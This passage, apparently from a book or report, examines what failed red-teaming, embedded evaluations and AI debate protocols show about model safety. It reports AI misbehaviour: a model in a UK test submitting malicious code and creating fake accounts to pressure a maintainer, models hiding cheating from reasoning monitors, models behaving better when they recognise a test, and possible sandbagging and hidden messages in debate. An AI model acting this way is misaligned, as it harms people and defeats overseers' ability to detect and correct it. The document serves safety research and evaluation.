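Whether red teamers find a flaw can depend heavily on who is attacking, as Anthropic's tests of a set of filters in early 2025 illustrate. The company reported that 183 people in a bug bounty spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak. It then invited the public to attack a revised version that refused fewer harmless requests. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants had passed all eight levels, and at least one of them had found a universal jailbreak. Because the two versions differed, the attackers' skill may not explain the whole change. Still, anyone who had read only the first result would have been too confident about the second system.

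Published defences often do much worse when other researchers retest them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates close to zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The 12 were not a random sample, so the result doesn't show how many defences in general would fail. But it suggests that a designer's own test is poor evidence that a defence works, since designers tend to test a defence with the same attacks they had in mind when they built it.

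In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences, newly accepted at a leading conference, that were meant to stop small changes to an image from fooling a classifier. They defeated six completely and one partly. Those seven had mainly disrupted the signal that attackers used to search for weaknesses, so the usual attacks failed even though the weaknesses remained.

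Large public exercises add people with different knowledge. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) lists common complaints about in-house red teaming: testers often know too much about the system, look for the harms the developer has listed, and resemble one another. Any adult US resident could apply to a 2024 exercise with the US standards agency NIST, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make three language models misbehave in everyday roles, for example by getting a meal planner to give harmful food advice. The organisers later drew on the 30 highest scorers to test office software. An exercise in Singapore looked for bias across nine countries and languages, which a team of English speakers would have struggled to find.

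A bigger crowd also makes far more attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which people made 1.8 million attacks on 22 AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about one in 30, made an agent break its rules. At that rate, a tester who tried ten attacks would see no failures 71% of the time. Nearly every agent broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

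To learn how much outside testers add, a developer would have to let them and its own testers test the same model, then compare their findings. OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar in 2025 when they tested each other's models. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic's explanation that no single team could think of all the useful tests.

### Evaluators inside the companies

For years, outside testers mostly received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gives three reasons why this access is too late or too limited. First, a model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release. Second, the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Third, the model may recognise that it is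 being tested. As an example of testing too late, Apollo cites an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team of six from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports. Anthropic can still require redactions, and its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

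METR's first assessment under these terms examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. That is roughly 1,100 hours of work, and METR had access to internal data that no jailbreak tester would see.

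METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk and could describe what was missing. Readers therefore knew that evidence had been withheld, but they could not check the reasoning and had to decide how far to trust METR.

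There is some reason to trust METR, because it has published a conclusion that Anthropic might not have liked. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but it also thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator's agreement with a developer is stronger evidence if the evaluator sometimes disagrees in public.

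OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role sounds like contract work, though he welcomes the programme as a whole.

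Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that keep them under control. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims they will assess. Three concern the absence of a fault: training did not encourage such behaviour, strong tests do not bring it out, and models have not attempted it in use inside the company. The fourth is that reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Unless the fourth claim is true, the third is poorly supported. Few companies have asked an outsider to check how likely attempts are to be detected as well as whether any have been recorded.

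The terms limit what the assessors can learn and publish. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. Transluce's public report will therefore leave out the period before release, when Apollo thinks some of the worst risks arise. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

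Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce writes that its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. The objection seems right for now, because being allowed to ask doesn't help outsiders much when they don't know what to ask for.

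More access won't help evaluators who lack the skill to use it. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stressed the importance of expertise and repeatable tests.

### Protection for testers nobody invited

The companies choose their embedded evaluators, who number a few dozen at most. Other researchers can test a public model without an invitation, but trying to produce harmful answers may break the developer's terms of service. The developer can then close their accounts or, in principle, sue them. Some researchers will therefore avoid the most revealing tests, which will make the model's public record look cleaner.

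*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules on reporting what they find. Developers would also promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts for that work, with independent reviewers deciding who qualifies. Software companies have made similar promises to security researchers for years.

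An obvious objection to the proposal is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Protecting conduct instead of job titles deals with much of this, since someone who used a dangerous answer or published it without warning the company would lose the protection. It would still be difficult to tell a researcher from a criminal by a few prompts, because both may type the same request. The promises would also be voluntary, and a company with a lot to hide would have the least reason to make them.

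In 2024, researchers also asked for an exemption from the US law against bypassing digital locks so that they could test AI systems for bias and other harms. The Copyright Office declined to recommend one, largely because it thought the obstacles came from the companies' control of their own platforms rather than from that law.

### Models that recognise a test

A bullet or fingerprint doesn't change when a forensic method is being tested. A fingerprint examiner may take more care in a known test, but a laboratory can slip test prints into ordinary casework. Software that behaves differently during a test can be harder to catch. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. The official results accurately measured the cars' emissions in the laboratory, but on the road some cars emitted up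 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

An AI model may learn to hide things from its testers without anyone programming it to. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical challenge for safety testing. They call for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and might hide its capabilities or aims.

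Test awareness can make failed challenges much weaker evidence of reliability. In the earlier example, five failed expert challenges lowered the chance that a system was unreliable from 50% to 3%. If the system is an AI model that recognises 90% of such campaigns and behaves well in those, each campaign's chance of exposing an unsafe model drops to 5%, and five failures lower the chance that the model is unsafe only from 50% to 44%. If the model recognises every such campaign, the testers have a shared blind spot and further campaigns add no evidence.

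In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by Apollo and OpenAI, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. OpenAI's o3 took such actions in 13% of tests before the training and 0.4% afterwards. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they were probably in a test, and models that thought so behaved better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests, although the researchers could not tell how much.

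In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute had turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards against hacking, and it reported that no harm resulted. To test whether the model had acted this way because it thought nothing was real, the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful.

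That result counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a model that suspects a test may not believe what the testers tell it. It also shows that a model's stated opinion of an action may reveal little about whether it will take that action. A safety test that only asked Mythos 5 about such attacks could have found no sign of a problem.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but also said more often that they were in a test. They may be safer, or better at spotting tests, or both. Counting only the runs in which a model didn't mention being tested would help a little, but a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and those runs may be easier in other ways. Evidence from ordinary use is better, which is one reason Apollo wants to examine what OpenAI's models have done inside the company.

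### Training that hides the signs of a fault

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating or deception. The reasoning can reveal a fault that the final answer doesn't show, but only if the model keeps writing down what it is doing.

Google found out by accident that training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* reports that shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts that went unmentioned, and that someone relying on the reasoning would therefore miss, rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The 61% fall alone therefore overstated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

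OpenAI researchers had seen the same thing in a deliberate experiment. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when it wrote that it intended to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to stop writing about cheating but continued to cheat.

Red teaming can hide a fault when developers train a model on the failures that testers find. In a 2024 experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere built models that misbehaved when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. Red teamers found other prompts that caused the same misbehaviour. The researchers then trained the models to stop misbehaving on those prompts, which worked, but the models still misbehaved when the trigger appeared. The researchers had planted this fault, so the experiment shows that such training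 can hide a fault, but not how often it does.

Developers can't stop correcting faults, and most corrections probably do some good. But once they have trained a model against a particular sign of trouble, the absence of that sign is weaker evidence than before. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) similarly complains that outsiders find it hard to tell whether a good score on an alignment benchmark published by a company reflects better behaviour or training that taught the model to game the benchmark. To judge a null result, a reader needs to know whether the developer used the same test, or the same kind of evidence, during training.

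### What carries over to a new version

AI companies replace their models every few months, so failing to find flaws in one version is only partial evidence about the next. Fingerprint evidence did not have this problem during its century in court, because fingers did not change.

Suppose five failed expert campaigns have left a 3% chance that a model is unsafe. The developer then releases an update that has a 10% chance of introducing a serious fault. If the update fixes nothing, the chance that the new version is unsafe is about 13% (1 − 0.97 × 0.9). Further tests of the old version cannot bring this chance below 10%. Five failed campaigns against the new version would bring it below 1%, provided the new fault is as easy to find as an old one.

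Nobody knows the real chance that an update introduces a fault, but small changes to a model can have large effects. Spelda and Stritecky cite experiments in which fewer than 100 training examples undid a model's safety training. Even harmless examples sometimes weakened it. A customer that adapts a tested model for its own business may therefore make it less safe, and the original developer's red teaming would not reveal this.

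Rerunning old tests takes little effort and catches faults that return, but developers often use the prompts that beat one version to train the next. If those prompts no longer work, the developer has good evidence that it fixed the known problems but learns much less about unknown ones. New versions also differ in what they can do. A model may have passed a test only because it could not carry out a long cyberattack, and its successor may be able to.

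A testing record goes out of date faster as development speeds up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. At that estimated rate, if each assessment still takes the same number of weeks, the models will change about twice as much during it.

One response is to test on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for a release. METR did this in a pilot exercise from 16 February to 16 March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives these exact dates, so readers can tell which models it covers and how old the evidence is.

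## Debate and trained critics as built-in challengers

Red teamers examine a model only occasionally, and the developer may have replaced it by the time they report. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, provides a challenger for every answer. The developer also sets the challenger's access, ability and reward, which were left to chance when the challengers were subpostmasters or people accused of burglary.

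If the challenger finds nothing wrong, the developer accepts the answer. The developer is still inferring that the answer is right from the absence of a successful challenge, but researchers can state the conditions this inference needs, and for some versions of debate they have proved that it works under those conditions.

### The original proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game with these rules:

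1. Two AI systems see the same question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater that gave the most true and useful information.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

Suppose two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped reading after any of the first three statements could have picked the wrong destination. The debate should therefore continue until one side gives up because it has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

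The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues offered some reasons to expect this, but treated it as a claim to test in each setting.

In the theory of computation, debate can let a judge check an answer that the judge could not work out alone. Suppose a debater claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion. The judge cannot count them, but can ask the debater for separate totals for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the overall count is wrong, at least one of these totals is wrong too, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in the same way, and after about 30 rounds a single number remains. The judge only has to check whether it is prime. By the same method, a judge with little computing power could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory,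 even if solving it directly would take longer than the age of the universe.

This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. In the example, the opponent has to know which half contains the error, and it might have to count the primes itself to find out.

### An answer that stands unless the critic objects

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the assumption of unlimited computing power for tasks that a system can write out as a list of steps, each of which a human could check. One of their examples is a review of the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The protocol works as follows:

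1. The first system carries out the task step by step. Where a step calls for human judgement, it estimates how likely a human is to say yes. For example, it might leave out a study and put the chance that a human would see a clear flaw in it at 75%.
2. The two systems jointly draw a random number, which turns the estimate into a yes or a no. Neither can steer the result, and later steps build on it.
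3. The second system, the critic, checks the step and may object.
4. If it objects, human raters look at that step only. If close to 75% of them see a clear flaw in the study, the first system wins. Otherwise the critic wins.
5. If the critic never objects, the first system's final answer stands.

Human raters settle disputes only during training. Once the system is in use, the first system's answer is "trusted, as long as B does not abort/point out a flaw", where B is the critic. Judge Hamilton applied the same reasoning to fingerprints, but here it comes with conditions. The critic sees every step, has enough computing power to redo the work, and is rewarded for finding errors. It also has to predict human judgements accurately, because no human is there to correct it.

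In the simplest version, where human judgements never vary, a wrong answer must contain at least one wrong step, and a critic that redoes the work will find it. The critic's silence therefore proves that the answer is right. A critic that caught only 90% of wrong answers would still provide strong evidence, since its silence would lower the chance that the answer is wrong from 50% to 9%.

The guarantee is weaker when human judgements vary. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. If the first system's answer has a 50% chance of being wrong, winning one debate may lower that chance only to 40%. If the debate were repeated 101 times independently, the majority verdict would be right about 98% of the time.

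The protocol's main attraction is that the amount of human judgement it needs does not grow with the length of the task, but that amount can still be very large. If shifting every human judgement by one percentage point moves the final answer by at most one point, the published protocol calls for about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. A practical version could probably use many fewer, because the constants in such proofs are usually far from the best possible.

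A more serious limitation is that the first system must write out the whole argument in a form that humans could check. A programmer under this rule would have to document every line thoroughly enough to answer in advance any criticism a reviewer might make. For a large program, that could take longer than writing the code, and some of what an AI system knows may have no such explanation.

### Flaws that neither side can find

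Debaters could avoid writing everything out by breaking a claim into parts and arguing about one part at a time, as in the prime-counting example. But the critic then has to know which part is wrong, and a dishonest debater can make that practically impossible with what researchers call an obfuscated argument.

A quick test can show that a very large number isn't prime, but if the number is the product of two secret primes, nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them. Some encryption relies on this. A dishonest debater could claim that such a number is prime, divide the possible factors into ten ranges, and say of each range that it contains none. The critic knows from the test that at least one of these statements is false, but it would have to find a factor to say which, so it has to guess. The debater then divides the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and the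 critic has to guess again.

If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a critic that picks a step at random finds the error once in 1,000 debates on average. It would need about 3,000 independent debates for a 95% chance of finding it. If the argument starts with a 50% chance of being wrong, each failure lowers that chance by less than 0.03 percentage points. Even though the critic has full access, a strong incentive to object and the information that the conclusion is false, its failure to point to an error is almost no evidence that the argument is sound.

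Letting the critic win by saying "there is a mistake somewhere" would not help, because it could say the same of any long, correct argument. A judge who checks a single step will nearly always find it sound, even when the argument is dishonest. Seema Misra's expert was in a similar position when he could only suggest how Horizon might have gone wrong, though he lacked records, whereas the critic lacks computing power.

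The problem also arose outside cryptography, in early tests of debate where people argued about physics questions. Skilled debaters could defend wrong answers with arguments whose flaws their opponents could not find.

### Making the arguer find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, shift the burden of finding the flaw to the system that built the argument. The critic becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each claim is:

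1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states how likely it thinks that answer is to be right.
2. The prover splits its claim into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The prover picks one whose probability it thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
5. The two repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

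If the prover correctly names the direction of the estimator's error, it earns more the larger the error is. It also earns a reward if the estimator's probabilities in one round are inconsistent with those in the round before. The rewards grow from round to round, so a prover that has been right all along can make up for earlier losses when the human finally decides.

Suppose the prover offers ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it gains nothing on average. The estimator can also rate the overall conclusion as almost certainly false, because one of the ten claims is certain to be false, so the prover no longer benefits from making an obfuscated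 argument.

The method can disadvantage honest provers. An estimator can attack a correct argument by doubting each part slightly, and if the conclusion needs every part to be true, these doubts can add up to a large one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim is given at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong.

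A conclusion that rests on most of the published studies can be quite stable. If two-thirds of the studies support a drug, about a quarter of the supporting ones would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives ρ = 4. A proof with 99 steps that must all be correct fails if one step is wrong, which gives ρ = 99.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. The stability assumption therefore limits the method's usefulness, but not its protection against wrong answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could hand mathematical claims to a computer proof checker and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That division looks more practical now that AI systems write checkable proofs of famous conjectures. But it leaves out unstable arguments that cannot be formalised, which may include many legal and engineering arguments.

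Two further gaps separate the theorem from a working system. First, the proof allows the estimator computing power that grows with the number of claims per round, by a factor of 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. Second, the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Its method for constructing one needs the right answers at every stage, so nobody could run it, and developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds an estimator as good.

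An earlier version of the theorem was successfully challenged. The preprint defined stability in a way that made the main result wrong, and three of the six researchers named on the 2026 version found and corrected the error.

### Choosing which claim to check at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The first debater splits its claim into parts and says which of them are true. If the critic objects that the claim depends too delicately on the parts, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks one part at random, with a higher chance for parts that matter more to the claim. They repeat the process with that part, and a human judges the last one.

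The critic doesn't need to know where the error is. Suppose the first debater says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support its claim, when most do not. At least a quarter of the papers it listed as supporting the claim must then be wrongly listed, so a critic that picks a paper from that list at random has at least a 25% chance of finding an error. If the debater instead says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single wrongly listed paper would reverse the result, and the critic can win by pointing this out, even if the count of 50 is right.

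If the debaters split claims through d levels, each with stability ρ, a wrong answer loses with a probability of at least 1 in ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64. About 190 runs would then be enough to catch a wrong answer with 95% probability, whereas checking every final claim could mean judging 99³ (about 970,000) claims. But the number of runs needed rises quickly with depth, and at ten levels a wrong answer might lose only once in about a million runs.

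People can only guess the chance that a challenge to Horizon or fingerprint evidence would detect an error. For debate, the theorem gives a minimum for that chance, so a developer can calculate how much evidence a run of failed challenges provides. The minimum holds whatever the first debater does, as long as the critic follows the rules and the human judges the last claim correctly.

Li and colleagues also prove that honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, which makes training less stable. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate also holds only on average over many questions, while the new one holds for each question.

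They also show that no protocol can succeed on such problems with many fewer human judgements unless it makes further assumptions about how those judgements work. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) makes such assumptions and does without the second debater. According to Li and colleagues, its methods work if the result would survive errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, or if the judgements follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition may hold for some summaries of evidence, but it is hard to see why human opinions would meet the second.

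### What a correct verdict leaves out

All these guarantees concern whether the final answer is right. Holland, Zhu and Xue point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that a debater can win honestly and still choose which true things to say. Suppose two systems debate whether a bridge is unsafe. One argues correctly that it is, but picks evidence that also suggests the owners neglected maintenance. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to believe that the owners neglected maintenance, which nobody has tested.

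Holland and colleagues proved that the first system in the doubly-efficient protocol can send a hidden message over a long debate without losing. The critic can win only by showing that an estimate is clearly wrong, so the first system can safely shift each estimate slightly up or down. Each shift is too small to matter in its own round, but the total information the shifts carry grows with the number of rounds and with the square of the shift size.

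The guarantee that shading leaves the result almost unchanged covers only very small shifts, up to about 0.04 percentage points in the case that would require 20 million human judgements. Hiding a message this way would need a debate on the order of six million steps. Debates in ordinary language leave far more room for shading, because a debater can choose its examples and emphasis, but the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also measures the information in the transcript, and doesn't show that a reader would notice that information or change their mind.

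One partial remedy is to let the critic object when the estimates over recent rounds lean consistently in one direction. A window of 256 rounds would be enough to catch estimates shaded by 0.04 points. However, this gives the judge more to check, and a debater could still hide information in ways that don't produce a consistent lean.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that the judge's own cognitive biases can also undermine debate. In its design, one set of instructions fixes the evidence, the claim under attack and the conclusion, while another controls the wording and how the facts lead to the conclusion. If a judge changes the verdict when only the second set changes, the facts cannot explain the change. The proofs above mostly assume that the judge gets small questions right apart from random variation. A judge swayed by wording would break that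 assumption by erring in a predictable direction, which both debaters could learn.

### What a developer would have to assume

A developer relying on debate would need more than a good protocol. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the full argument a company might make that an AI system is safe. Their example is a system that does AI research inside the company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a paper after a fixed period, such as 12 hours.

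The argument needs four claims to hold:

- training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible
- the best way to play is to give correct answers
- the system stays about as accurate in use as it was in training
- a small number of wrong answers or actions cannot cause a disaster.

The protocols above apply mainly to the second claim. The first depends on what happens in training, where Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training never reinforces it. For example, a critic might never use a good counterargument that it did not want humans to learn about. The developer would then see the same clean record as if the answers had been right. Buhl and colleagues write that they don't currently know how to rule this out.

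Buhl and colleagues suggest ways to check whether a debater is holding back a better strategy. A developer could freeze one debater and keep training the other to beat it. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding back. Developers could also examine the model's internal workings, though Buhl and colleagues expect this to require new methods.

To keep the system accurate in use, developers would continue to debate its answers and actions and retrain it at regular intervals. They would also debate the finished paper several times and use it only if it passed every time. The same flaw could still get through each time if the debates shared a blind spot.

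The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose it takes ten, and the system performs 1,000 actions before the data centre is reset. If each action has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being bad, the chance of ten or more bad actions is about one in nine million. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, it is 54%. Independence is a generous assumption for a system that might be planning sabotage, so the developer would need a firm limit on the number of bad actions rather than just a low average.

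Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". They also limit it to settings where a few mistakes are tolerable, so a system that could do catastrophic damage with a single action would need a different argument.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

In the first experiment, in 2018, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which digit a handwritten image showed. The programs argued by revealing pixels rather than through language, and the judge was a simple image classifier that saw only those few pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% when it saw four. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested whether competition brings out the right evidence when the evidence is reliable.

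In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues tested debate with human participants. Experienced debaters read a long story and argued over the answer to a question about it, while the judges saw only the passages the debaters quoted. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of the sessions with one adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter.

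The researchers traced 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which should become less common as debaters become more skilled. With a single adviser instead of a debate, 52% of the errors came from the adviser hiding the relevant evidence, and a more skilled adviser would probably make this problem worse.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same kind of reading test but replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges who saw neither the story nor a debate were right 60% of the time, and judges that were weaker language models were right 48% of the time. After a debate, the human judges were right 88% of the time and the model judges 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges find the truth, which supports the hope that lying is harder than refuting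 a lie.

These figures can roughly measure how strong a verdict is as evidence because the researchers knew the right answers. Courts have no comparable figure for their own verdicts on software. If human judges are 88% accurate whichever side is right, a verdict in favour of an answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.14 (0.12 ÷ 0.88) and would lower the chance that the answer is wrong from 50% to 12%.

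But in both experiments the judge's main handicap was not having read the story. A judge could check a quotation, and a good quotation often settled the question. A person supervising a very capable AI system may have all the documents and still be unable to follow the reasoning. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues studied this difference using language models as both debaters and judges, on tasks that included mathematics, programming and logic as well as reading. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser was as likely to argue for the wrong answer as the right one. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

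Buhl and colleagues drew the same distinction a year later from a wider set of studies. They also noted that most experiments had used the same reading-comprehension dataset and simple debates that hardly broke claims into parts, so the protocols with the strongest guarantees had barely been tested.

In the 2025 study *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people with differing prior beliefs to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Debate between two AI advisers made their judgments 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate than advice from a single adviser did. The gain was smaller for people who began with sceptical views.

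In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how often oversight succeeds when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the weaker of two chess players would expect to score about 9%, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of debate games but only 10% of games in which the overseer had to find a backdoor hidden in code. The proofs that assume evenly matched debaters do not apply to a gap this wide.

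### Critics trained to find errors

Some developers train a critic without a full debate. The critic lists the problems it finds in a piece of work, and a human or another model decides whether the complaints are justified.

Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic to review computer code, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases, and it caught more bugs than those reviewers did. The researchers also ran it on ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated flawless, and it identified hundreds of errors. No errors had been recorded in those examples because the first reviewers had missed them.

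The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports. Training that rewards a critic only for objecting will produce one that objects to everything. Its rare silences might be informative, but the judge would receive many false complaints and could start to ignore the real ones.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, added a second critic to deal with false complaints from the first. In the method, which Zhihong Shao and colleagues published in 2025, one model criticises a mathematical proof and another criticises the criticism. Li and colleagues describe this as similar to debate. The first critic learned to match experts' grades for proofs, but it could give the right grade while citing faults that didn't exist, so the second critic checked whether the faults were real. This raised the average quality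 score of the first critic's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its grades less accurate. A model trained with these critics scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard mathematics contest for undergraduates.

Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because experts largely agree on whether a proof is correct. The result shows that training against a good critic can produce much better work, but not how to train a critic for questions on which experts disagree or can no longer follow the argument. In those cases, the critic's accuracy would be as hard to judge as the original answer. Researchers can learn something about the critic's accuracy by planting errors for it to find, though this method has its own problems.

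### How the three kinds of challenger compare

Debate improves on courts most in the challenger's access and incentives, because a developer can give the critic the whole argument and reward it for every real error it finds. It improves less on skill, because a critic that is a copy of the system it checks will be as skilled as that system but is also likely to miss the same things.

Debate also doesn't guarantee a public record. A developer can easily log every objection, but none of the protocols requires it to publish the log. Outsiders who hear only that the critic found nothing are no better off than readers of a red-teaming summary.

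| | Courts | Red teams | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The system's owner often holds the code and error logs, and a defendant may need a court order to see them | The developer decides, from public access only to internal data | The critic sees the argument, though perhaps not everything the other system knows |
| Reward | Defendants want to win, but plea deals and settlements pay them to stop | Fees, bounties and reputation, sometimes from the company under test | Training pays the critic to win, but a model may hold back |
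| Skill | Most defendants lack experts | Varies widely, and new testers often find new faults | Evenly matched if both are copies of one model, with shared blind spots likely |
| Judging | Judges often lack the expertise and follow earlier rulings | The developer often decides what counts as a failure | A human or a model judges one small claim, and may have biases that debaters can exploit |
| Record | Guilty pleas and private settlements leave little trace | Developers may redact or delay reports | Easy to log in full, but the developer chooses whether to publish |

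## Checking that the challengers can find faults

The value of a null result depends on how likely the challengers were to find a fault if one existed. Most of the figures for this chance in earlier examples were made up, but developers can measure the real one by planting faults and counting how many the challengers find.

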